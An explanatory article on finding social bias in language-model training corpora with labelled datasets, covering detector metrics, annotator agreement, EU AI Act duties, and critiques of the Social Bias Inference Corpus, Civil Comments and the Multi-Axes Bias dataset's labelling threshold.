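# Detecting social bias in the training data of language models with labelled datasets

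## What social bias in training text is and how labels are used to find it

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting words in a corpus, a body of text that developers collect mostly from the web and that can contain trillions of words. Much of that text expresses people's prejudices about one another, and the model learns some of them along with grammar and facts. Because nobody can read a corpus of that size, researchers label each text in a much smaller collection as biased or unbiased, use those labels to build an automatic detector, and run the detector on the rest.

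### Social bias, data bias and model bias

Social bias is unfair prejudice for or against a group of people, or a stereotype about that group, expressed in text or in a model's behaviour. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group's traits or behaviour. A demographic axis is a characteristic, such as gender, religion or age, that defines a social group.

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural asymmetries of power. This definition covers both representational harms (stereotyping, derogatory language, misrepresentation, norms that leave a group out, systems that perform worse for some groups) and allocational harms (direct or indirect discrimination). Labels on text apply almost entirely to representational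 harms, such as demeaning a group, because allocational harms come from decisions, such as refusing a loan.

Gallegos and colleagues also call "bias" a normative and subjective term that depends on context and culture, and they criticise research on it for often failing to state who is harmed and why the behaviour is harmful. This is a practical problem for anyone building a dataset, because a label of "biased" records somebody's judgement about what is unfair, and two careful people can hold different standards.

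Data bias is bias that researchers can measure in the text a model trains on, while model bias shows in the trained model's outputs. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of bias, both of which count as model bias here. "Intrinsic" bias sits in a model's internal representations or outputs whatever the task, and "extrinsic" bias appears when the model performs a particular task.

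Bias in training data only loosely predicts bias in the model. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak points out that a model trained on well-sampled, unbiased data can still make biased decisions because of its training objective, the length of training or the compression of the finished model. Adding data does not always remove bias. It may help a medical model trained on too few cases of women with heart attacks, but it will do little for a résumé screener whose input variables are proxies for gender. In experiments on language models, cleaner data has likewise not reliably produced less biased models, so any claim about a model's bias requires testing the model itself.

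Many well-known fairness datasets are designed to test a model's responses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks made of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive". A researcher compares the model's responses to the two sentences. A dataset for detecting bias in training data instead contains texts, each labelled with a judgement, from which a detector can learn to judge new texts.

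Some data bias is visible in a single text, and some appears only across many texts. An annotator can mark a slur, or a claim that everyone from some country is lazy, without seeing anything else. The sentence "She stayed at home with the children" is not biased on its own, but if a corpus contains a million sentences like it and only a few thousand about fathers, a model can still learn that childcare is women's work. Guo and colleagues give a similar example, in which men are over-represented in text about leadership or science and women are mentioned more often in caregiving roles. A detector that reads one text at a time will miss this pattern even if it labels every text correctly.

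Researchers look for social bias by counting how often a corpus mentions each group, and in what contexts, and then comparing the counts with a reference. Choosing the reference is a judgement. For example, an archive of reports on a women's football league looks badly skewed if the reference is equal shares for men and women, but few people would want to correct it.

### From labelled texts to a changed corpus

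Most projects in this area go through four steps:

1. Collect texts and label them. People may do the labelling, or the researchers may use automatic annotation, in which a rule, a classifier or a language model assigns the labels and no person judges each text.
2. Train a bias classifier on the labelled dataset, or prompt a language model with a few examples from it.
3. Run the resulting detector over a corpus that has no labels.
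4. Decide what to do with the texts it flags: remove them, rebalance the corpus by adding or reweighting other texts, or rewrite them, for instance by swapping "he" and "she".

The detector learns to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones, so the quality of the labelling limits every later step. Zhang and colleagues compare the sources of fairness datasets. Natural text from Wikipedia, Reddit or the web shows language as people use it. Sentences built from templates give the researcher tight control but little variety. Crowdsourcing, in which many paid or volunteer workers write or label the material, yields large datasets of uneven quality, and the workers' backgrounds can bias the labels. Text written by a language model is easy to produce in large amounts but is less rich and more predictable than natural text. Most of the datasets are in English only, although prejudice takes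 different forms in different languages.

Which mistakes matter depends on the fourth step. Someone who only wants to know how much of a corpus is biased can tolerate many errors if their rate is known. Someone who deletes every flagged text cannot, because each false alarm removes harmless writing, quite possibly writing by or about the group the filter was meant to protect.

### Kinds of label

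Some datasets that researchers use to find social bias label something else, commonly toxicity, hate speech, stereotypes or regard. Toxicity is rude or abusive language likely to drive people out of a discussion, whether or not it concerns a group. Hate speech, by most definitions, attacks a group or its members because of who they are. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group. Regard is whether a text portrays a group positively, neutrally or negatively.

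The sentence "Women are naturally better at looking after children" gets different labels depending on what annotators are asked to find. It has low toxicity because it is polite, and it is not hate speech because it attacks nobody. It does state a stereotype, and it also expresses positive regard for women. Most annotators asked only "Is this biased?" would probably say yes. A filter trained on toxicity labels would keep the sentence in the corpus but remove a foul-mouthed complaint about a referee that mentions no group. When a researcher pools datasets with different kinds of label, "biased" therefore has several meanings in the combined label column, and a detector trained on that column learns some mixture of them.

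### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled texts that were not used to train it and count its hits and misses. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 texts, of which annotators judged 100 to be biased.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: biased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Annotators: unbiased | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

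Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of biased texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 59%. Because the formula multiplies the two, F1 is high only when both are high.

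Accuracy, the share of all texts judged correctly, is 89% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. Many papers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the biased class with the F1 for the unbiased class. Here it is about 76%, well above the 59% F1 for the biased class, which is the class the detector is meant to find.

Precision also depends on how common biased text is, which causes problems in the third step. Suppose a detector with the same recall and false positive rate runs over a corpus in which only 1% of texts are biased. In every 1,000 texts, it will correctly flag 8 of the 10 biased ones and wrongly flag 99 unbiased ones. Precision falls from 47% to about 7%. The detector flags nearly 11% of the corpus, so a reader who takes that figure as the prevalence (the true share of biased texts) overstates it more than tenfold.

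A correction exists. The flagged share equals recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence), so that

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

For the table this gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is right. The formula works only if recall and the false positive rate are the same on the corpus as on the test texts. These rates may well change when a detector tested on social media posts is run over encyclopaedia articles or court judgments, and the only way to find out is to label a sample of the new corpus.

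One overall false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Guo and colleagues recount a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and others that hate speech detectors disproportionately flagged African-American English as offensive. Gallegos and colleagues describe a general check for such gaps, which they call group fairness. It calculates a measure, such as the false positive rate, separately for each group and requires that no two groups differ by more than a small, fixed amount.

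### Agreement between annotators

All of these figures are calculated on the assumption that the annotators are correct. One partial test is whether annotators working separately give the same text the same label.

The raw rate of agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 texts and each mark ten as biased, with four in common. They agree on 88 texts. If they had each marked ten texts at random, they would still agree on about 82, because both would leave most texts marked "unbiased". Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

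Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of annotators, texts that some of them skipped, and graded scales on which 1 and 2 are a smaller disagreement than 1 and 5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

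Annotators can disagree even when they work carefully. Shrishak lists several causes of bad labels: distraction, prejudice among annotators from outside the population where the system will operate, and texts for which more than one label could be right. In the last case, the disagreement reflects a real ambiguity, which a majority vote hides. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because annotators who share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. Automatic annotation may provide no second label to compare. A rule gives the same text the same label every time, whether or not the label is correct, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

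### Why developers audit corpora

Shrishak notes that developers of generative AI train models on large amounts of uncurated web text, often without knowing enough about what is in it. Other organisations then build applications on the resulting model, and all of those applications inherit any bias it has. An audit of the corpus can catch a problem before that happens, and it works the same way for any kind of model. Shrishak also warns that developers who check only the data may wrongly believe they have dealt with all the bias. He adds that regulators can audit the datasets only if they have access to them.

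In the European Union, the law is another reason. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses bias in data in two places, and one is much stricter than the other.

The strict duty is in Article 10, which covers high-risk AI systems only. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, current as of 27 July 2026, the governance of training, validation and testing data must include:

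- an examination for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that Union law prohibits
- appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found
- the identification of gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and of ways to address them.

The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The governance practices must cover annotation and labelling, among other operations. For high-risk systems whose developers do not train a model on data, these requirements apply only to the testing data.

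Article 10 does not prescribe a measure, threshold or kind of label. Its standard is also narrower than social bias as researchers define it, because a stereotype in the data counts only if it is likely to lead to one of the listed harms. The article does not specify how far the duty extends to the original training data when a company builds a product, such as a recruitment tool, on someone else's language model.

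No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published by then.

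The same amendment added Article 4a, which allows providers to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article extends this permission to providers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

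Providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, have had a lighter duty since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, and Annex XI, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires this to cover the training data, including "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". Providers must describe these methods, but the duty sets no standard for how well the methods must work.

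The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) provides a form for carrying out this duty. Companies that sign the voluntary code commit to documenting all the information listed in the form, keeping it up to date and retaining old versions until ten years after the model's release. According to Moody's *Artificial Intelligence*, the form covers measures to detect identifiable biases. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request the documentation, but the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of it. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet the Act's conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

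## Two human-labelled sources: the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Civil Comments

Many larger bias datasets reuse labels from two hand-labelled collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus holds about 45,000 social media posts, with annotators' notes on which group each offensive post targets and what it implies about that group. Civil Comments holds about two million comments from news sites, rated for toxicity. Its raters did not judge whether a comment was biased, so anyone who uses their ratings as bias labels is assuming that toxicity indicates bias.

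### The Social Bias Inference Corpus

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus to capture prejudice that a post implies without stating it. A search for slurs would miss the paper's example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which most listeners infer that women are less qualified.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered these questions about each post:

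1. Could the post be offensive or disrespectful to anyone? (yes, maybe, no)
2. Did the author intend to offend? (yes, probably, probably not, no)
3. Does the post contain or allude to sexual content? (yes, maybe, no)
4. Does it offend a group, or only an individual?
5. Which group does it refer to or target? (Workers chose from a list or wrote their own answer.)
6. What stereotype about the group does it refer to or imply? (Workers wrote two to four short phrases.)
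7. Does the author seem to belong to the group? (yes, maybe, no)

In one post, the writer complains of being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. The corpus labels the post as offensive, but not intentionally so, and as having no sexual content. It lists the targeted group as Korean people and the implied statement as "have weird names", and the writer does not seem to belong to that group. A dataset with a single "biased" column would leave out most of this information.

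Workers saw the questions about groups only if they had marked the post as possibly offensive. A worker who found "Women are naturally better at looking after children" harmless therefore never recorded the stereotype. The corpus probably covers insulting stereotypes much better than polite or flattering ones.

Sap and colleagues looked for posts in places where prejudice is common, because toxic posts make up less than 4% of online content, according to an estimate they cite.

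| Origin | Posts |
|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes | 13,934 |
| Reddit posts collected as possible microaggressions (subtle slights) | 2,011 |
| Three Twitter datasets that other researchers had labelled for abuse | 16,688 |
| Gab and Stormfront, sites with white-supremacist communities | 7,731 |
| Two subreddits that Reddit banned | 4,308 |

In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, workers answered that a post was offensive 44.8% of the time. A detector's precision on this corpus is therefore a poor estimate of its precision on ordinary web text, where offensive posts are far rarer. Nearly a third of the posts are from joke forums, so a detector may also learn to associate the format of a joke with prejudice.

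The Social Bias Inference Corpus has 147,139 annotations, covering 1,414 groups and about 32,000 different implied statements. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 82.4% of the time on average, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45.

| Question | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 76% | 0.51 |
| Intended to offend | 75% | 0.46 |
| Sexual content | 94% | 0.62 |
| Aimed at a group | 74% | 0.48 |
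| Which group | 80.2% | 0.50 |
| Author belongs to the group | 94% | 0.17 |

Alpha is low in the last row because workers answered yes to that question only about 5% of the time. None of the alphas reaches 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Sap and colleagues compare their average alpha with the 0.22 from an earlier study of hate speech labels, and by that standard the corpus is good. Still, pairs of workers disagreed about whether a post was offensive about a quarter of the time.

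To test classifiers on the corpus, Sap and colleagues reduced each worker's answer to yes or no, counting "maybe" and "probably" as yes, and then took the majority. A post that two workers thought might be offensive and a third found harmless was therefore labelled offensive. Their best classifier, trained from the language model GPT-2, reached an F1 of 79% for offensiveness and 70% for whether a post targets a group. It did worse at writing out the implied statement and often produced a generic stereotype about the group that had little to do with the post.

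Some labels need careful interpretation even where the annotators followed their instructions. In one post, the speaker is bothered by all-female casts but has "literally never noticed" the hundreds of films with no female characters. Annotators wrote that the post implies women are not good actors, but it seems to mock people who think that. Their answer is defensible because the question covers any stereotype a post refers to. However, a researcher who takes the answer to mean that the post is "biased against women" will train a detector to flag criticism of prejudice.

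Documentation can also introduce errors. According to a third-party dataset card, also titled *Social Bias Frames*, 0 means a group and 1 means an individual in the column for question 4. But the card's example has a 1 beside a post about "mixed folks", which suggests the reverse. If so, a script that follows the written explanation would label attacks on groups as insults to individuals, and vice versa.

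### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in for news sites. When it shut down in 2017, the company behind it released an archive of public comments that readers of about 50 English-language sites had posted since 2015. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse and disinformation, then had crowdworkers label the comments.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters marked each comment in Civil Comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to a Jigsaw presentation published by Data Council, the question was whether the comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make the rater leave a discussion. Raters also judged several subtypes of toxicity, including insults, threats and identity attacks.

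Jigsaw released the individual ratings alongside the totals. In *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) counted 15.9 million toxicity judgements by 8,899 raters on the 1.8 million comments in the training portion, an average of about nine per comment and nearly 1,800 per rater. Most comments had up to ten raters, but a few had thousands, which Jigsaw attributes to its sampling and its checks on rater accuracy.

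The toxicity score is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, according to the documentation from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the dataset. A score of 0.5 therefore means that half the raters thought the comment was toxic, not that the comment is moderately toxic.

With so few raters, the score is also a rough estimate. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic. Ten of them picked at random would still give it a score of 0.5 or more about 37% of the time. Jigsaw counted scores of 0.5 and above as toxic in a public competition that used the data, so the labels of many comments near that threshold depend on chance. The Multi-Axes Bias dataset, covered in the next section, also uses a threshold to turn these scores into bias labels.

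Raters did not see the comment that the author was replying to, which probably affected their answers. In controlled experiments, *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the context. Civil Comments now includes a small additional set of 9,969 comments whose raters could see the earlier comment.

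About 448,000 comments also have identity labels. Jigsaw took a random sample of around 250,000 comments and added a roughly equal number that a model or a word search had flagged as likely to mention an identity. Raters then answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. The 24 options cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Human raters could catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for the word "gay" would miss.

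These labels show whether a comment mentions a group, but not whether it attacks one. A comment that calls a politician an idiot for insulting Muslims is labelled as toxic and as mentioning Muslims, and so is a comment that abuses Muslims. The identity attack score comes closer to measuring social bias, but it may still be low for politely worded prejudice.

In the data, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention gay people. A classifier can learn from this pattern to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues saw this in Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector, which they tested on simple made-up sentences. When they paired a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" with a toxic sentence about something else, an early version gave the toxic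 one the higher score only 43% of the time, less often than chance. Jigsaw added non-toxic training examples that mention such groups, and a later version got 91% of these pairs right. The improvement on real comments was smaller and showed mainly in short ones.

### Dialect

The finding on African-American English that Guo and colleagues recount bears on how far annotators' labels can be trusted. It comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied two sets of tweets. One has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and the other has about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". The Social Bias Inference Corpus takes about a third of its posts from these two sets, but with fresh annotations.

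Sap and colleagues used a word-based model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the smaller dataset and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the larger one.

They then trained a classifier on each set. The classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in the English typical of White users. Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it was higher for African-American English (94.3%) than for the other group (87.5%). Both figures for African-American English can be correct only if non-offensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the dialect's test tweets, so annotators must have marked nearly all the rest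 as offensive.

The smaller set's compilers had searched for hate speech terms, so the tweets might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by running the classifiers on other tweets. On a general collection, both classifiers marked tweets in African-American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in White-aligned English. On tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race, the classifier from the smaller set assigned 20.0% of the probability to "offensive" for Black participants and 13.5% for White participants. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

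Their experiment with annotators does not need that assumption, because they gave the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African-American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. When workers said whether the tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference, reducing "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

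So part of the label reflects what the annotator knows about the author, which a plain text file leaves out. It is less certain that the lower figures are correct, because three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced once the instructions mentioned race.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) provide independent support for the broader finding. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, they trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

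### Annotators' beliefs and identities

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that recruiting more Black annotators would be a sufficient remedy. In the first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African-American English and five contained swearing. Participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism and support for unrestricted speech.

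The higher people scored on the scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. The correlation with conservative politics was −0.44. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale).

The pattern was much weaker for African-American English. People who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was 0.09. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts, contrary to what the researchers had expected. People with traditional values were more bothered by swearing, with a correlation of 0.25.

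The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so a second study more closely resembled an ordinary labelling project. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rating each one. Conservatives rated the posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist. Annotators who scored high on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

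Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in racist beliefs. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they describe this part as a pilot.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) finds that the effect depends on both who the annotator is and which group the text targets. Transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while atheists and young adults underestimated hate against people with impaired hearing or sight. The study does not repeat the dialect experiment, but it supports the general point that an annotator's identity can shift a label. It also separates disagreement from bias. Some groups of annotators disagreed often,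 but their errors went in both directions and cancelled out, while other groups agreed closely on most texts but were far off on the few they got wrong.

### Groups that US corpora miss

Annotators can record only the prejudice they recognise. Those who labelled the Social Bias Inference Corpus all lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% were White. Civil Comments has no separate label for Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, so a comment about them would fall under "other race or ethnicity", along with comments about every other racial or ethnic group without its own label.

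In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023), Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues tried to build a dataset for New Zealand. They had GPT-2 complete prompts about Māori, Pacific and White New Zealanders, such as "The Māori person worked as". Three annotators labelled the regard of the 285 resulting texts as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree and knowledge of the country, and one was Māori.

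The annotators all gave the same label to just 96 texts, about a third. This is a stricter test than the pairwise agreement in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, so the two figures are not comparable. Some texts were hard to label because the language model had written muddled sentences. In one, a White New Zealander was "very nice" but the family had been in contact with the police.

The annotators also disagreed about texts that were clearly written. "Māori can read and write" looks positive, but they felt that it carries a wider social implication. They also had to decide whether a job as a janitor is negative. Labelling it negative would encode contempt for poorly paid work in the dataset, but otherwise a model that makes every Māori person a labourer would pass. An annotator from elsewhere could also easily miss that a text about a Māori person who earned money by selling land to White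 people touches on the loss of Māori land under colonisation.

Yogarajan and colleagues decided not to publish the data because the labels varied so much. They had labelled a model's output rather than its training text, but an auditor of a New Zealand corpus would face the same disagreements. They suggest using several teams of annotators, each with at least one member of the minority group, and having the annotators discuss the texts they disagree on.

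*LIBRA* (2025) used local sources on a much larger scale, drawing on 367,384 news articles and broadcast transcripts from New Zealand media to produce 167,712 test items about eight groups. These items test a model's responses, so they do not supply the labels that a detector for training text would need.

### A majority label or every judgement

When annotators disagree, researchers usually keep the majority's answer. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does this with Civil Comments by converting the fraction of raters who applied each label into a yes or a no. A majority vote gives a classifier a label to learn and provides the single right answer per text that precision, recall and the prevalence formula require. It also removes much of the error if annotators differ because of tiredness or misreading.

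A majority vote hides the judgement of people who are always outnumbered. Suppose two of ten raters belong to the group that a comment demeans, and only those two recognise the insult. The comment scores 0.2 and is labelled "not toxic", the same label as a comment that no rater found toxic. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 4% of the workers were Black. If workers had taken equal numbers of posts at random, only about one post in nine would have had at least one Black annotator among its three.

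The alternative is to keep each person's judgement and model the differences. In the simplest version, a classifier learns to predict the fraction of raters who would object, which the Civil Comments scores already allow. A more ambitious classifier predicts how a particular annotator, or people with a particular identity or set of beliefs, would answer. Sap and colleagues recommend modelling this variation and want dataset builders to report annotators' attitudes and demographics.

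Marchiori Manerba and colleagues measured how closely 8,034 Civil Comments raters, each of whom had judged at least ten comments, matched the aggregated labels on comments about 17 identities. The raters fell into six clusters. One cluster, with 13% of the raters, matched poorly on all identities. Three small clusters matched fairly well except on a single identity each: mental disability, women and Buddhists. An average over all comments would hide these exceptions. However, the analysis treats the aggregated labels as correct, so it cannot distinguish a prejudiced rater from a perceptive one in the minority.

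Keeping every annotator's judgement also keeps those of people who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts. Someone must still decide whose view counts, and a filter must either keep a text or remove it. But keeping all the judgements makes that decision visible and lets other users of the data make it differently.

Marchiori Manerba and colleagues cite a proposal by Paul Röttger and others that dataset builders should choose their aim beforehand. Builders who want to enforce one definition should write it out in detail and treat labels that depart from it as mistakes, while those who want to know how different people react should keep the disagreements. For an audit under a fixed legal or company standard, the first approach seems better. It doesn't guarantee unbiased labels, though, because the two sets of tweets in the dialect study also had detailed definitions, and their labels still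 correlated with dialect.

Users of the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Civil Comments can choose how to combine the annotators' judgements, because both datasets were released with the individual judgements included. The Social Bias Inference Corpus also gives each annotator's age, gender, race and politics. However, it has only about three judgements per post, so it can show that people disagreed but seldom how a whole demographic group would have answered.

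## The Multi-Axes Bias dataset: two million labels set by a threshold

The Multi-Axes Bias dataset (MAB) combines most of Civil Comments with the Social Bias Inference Corpus and labels every text "biased" or "unbiased". In *Bipol*, Alkhaled, Adewumi and Sabry (2023) used one numerical rule to convert the two sources' existing toxicity and offensiveness ratings into these labels, so no annotator decided whether a text was biased. They needed a large training set for the classifiers used in bipol, their score for how biased a whole dataset is.

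### Construction

The Civil Comments part is the version that Jigsaw released for its public competition. Alkhaled and colleagues used 1,902,194 comments, 1,804,874 from the training set and 97,320 from a test set. They evidently left out a second test set of the same size, which appears in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. From the Social Bias Inference Corpus they took the aggregated version, which has one row per post and averages the workers' answers. They dropped duplicates and replaced 1,373,088 occurrences of people's names with PERSON.

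The rule labels a text biased if its score is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Civil Comments, the score is toxicity. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, it is the average answer to the question of whether the post could be offensive.

| Set | Biased | Unbiased | Total | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 533,544 | 1,209,433 | 1,742,977 | 30.6% |
| Validation | 32,338 | 69,649 | 101,987 | 31.7% |
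| Test | 33,470 | 68,541 | 102,011 | 32.8% |
| All | 599,352 | 1,347,623 | 1,946,975 | 30.8% |

Alkhaled and colleagues say the Social Bias Inference Corpus has 147,139 samples, but that is its number of annotations. Judging from the totals, only 44,781 posts went into MAB, which fits the corpus's count of about 45,000. The test set supports this, since its 102,011 texts are exactly the 97,320 Civil Comments test items plus the 4,691 posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus's test set. The corpus therefore supplies just 2.3% of MAB's texts, though it is the only one of the two sources whose annotators wrote down implied stereotypes.

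The name "multi-axes" refers to the 12 demographic axes that the sources cover between them, including gender, religion, disability, age and politics. The label does not record which axis a comment concerns. A comment marked "biased" could be prejudiced along any of the 12 axes, or none. Fewer than a quarter of the comments in Civil Comments have identity labels that would help a user find out.

Replacing names with PERSON protects privacy but removes evidence about who is being insulted. An insult aimed at a party leader can also insult the party's supporters, while the same words aimed at another commenter are a private quarrel. When both names are masked, readers and classifiers often cannot tell the two cases apart.

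### One vote in ten

A toxicity score is the fraction of raters who objected to a comment. If ten people rated the comment, one objection gives it a score of 0.1, which is enough for MAB to label it biased. With fewer raters, one objection gives a higher score, such as 0.33 with three. For any comment with ten raters or fewer, "unbiased" therefore means that no rater objected. A comment with eleven or more raters needs at least two objections to be labelled biased.

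Most posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus had three annotators, and one "yes" is also enough to pass the threshold for these posts. A single "maybe" is enough too if it counts as half a yes, because the average is then 0.17. Sap and colleagues had required a majority when they trained classifiers on the same posts.

Because one rater's objection can decide a comment's label, the label also depends on how many raters saw the comment. This table shows the probability that at least one rater would have objected if Jigsaw had drawn the raters at random.

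| Share of all possible raters who would object | With 3 raters | With 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |

A comment that 95% of people find harmless would be labelled "biased" about 14% of the time with three raters and about 40% of the time with ten. With several thousand raters, it would almost certainly be labelled "unbiased".

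Alkhaled and colleagues give three reasons for the threshold, one of which is that minority views should count. They point out that some comments had as many as 4,936 raters, so a score of 0.1 can represent about 494 people, whose view it seems wrong to dismiss. The principle is sound, because a majority vote ignores people who are always outnumbered, and a threshold of 0.1 can keep their judgement. A low threshold should also catch some of the polite prejudice that most raters do not flag.

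But the argument starts from the rarest case. According to the paper, comments had three to ten raters on average, and for those the view in question is one person's. That person may have noticed an insult that the others missed, or may have been tired, or may dislike swearing or African-American English. The rule labels the comment "biased" in all of these cases, so a single rater who dislikes the dialect is enough to give a tweet-like comment written in it that label.

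MAB could have kept most of the benefit by requiring two votes out of ten. A comment that 5% of people object to would then get the label 9% of the time instead of 40%, while a comment that 30% object to would still get it 85% of the time. The data needed for such a rule exists, since the fields listed in Hugging Face's *jigsaw unintended bias* include the number of people who rated each comment for toxicity.

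The second reason is that a higher threshold would worsen the class imbalance, leaving even fewer biased texts for a classifier to learn from. This makes training harder, but it doesn't affect whether any particular comment is biased. Developers can handle the imbalance without changing the labels, for example by showing the classifier the rarer class more often or by giving mistakes on it more weight. Alkhaled and colleagues suggest enlarging the biased class with counterfactual data augmentation (rewriting sentences with the group swapped) or with generated text.

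The third reason is that they checked several random comments and found that the threshold gave sensible results. They print one that scored above 0.1 but far below 0.5. The commenter predicts that the yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, the state's oil fund, will fall to zero within three years, and that Democrats will "moan, wail, and scream" because there is no more of other people's money to give away.

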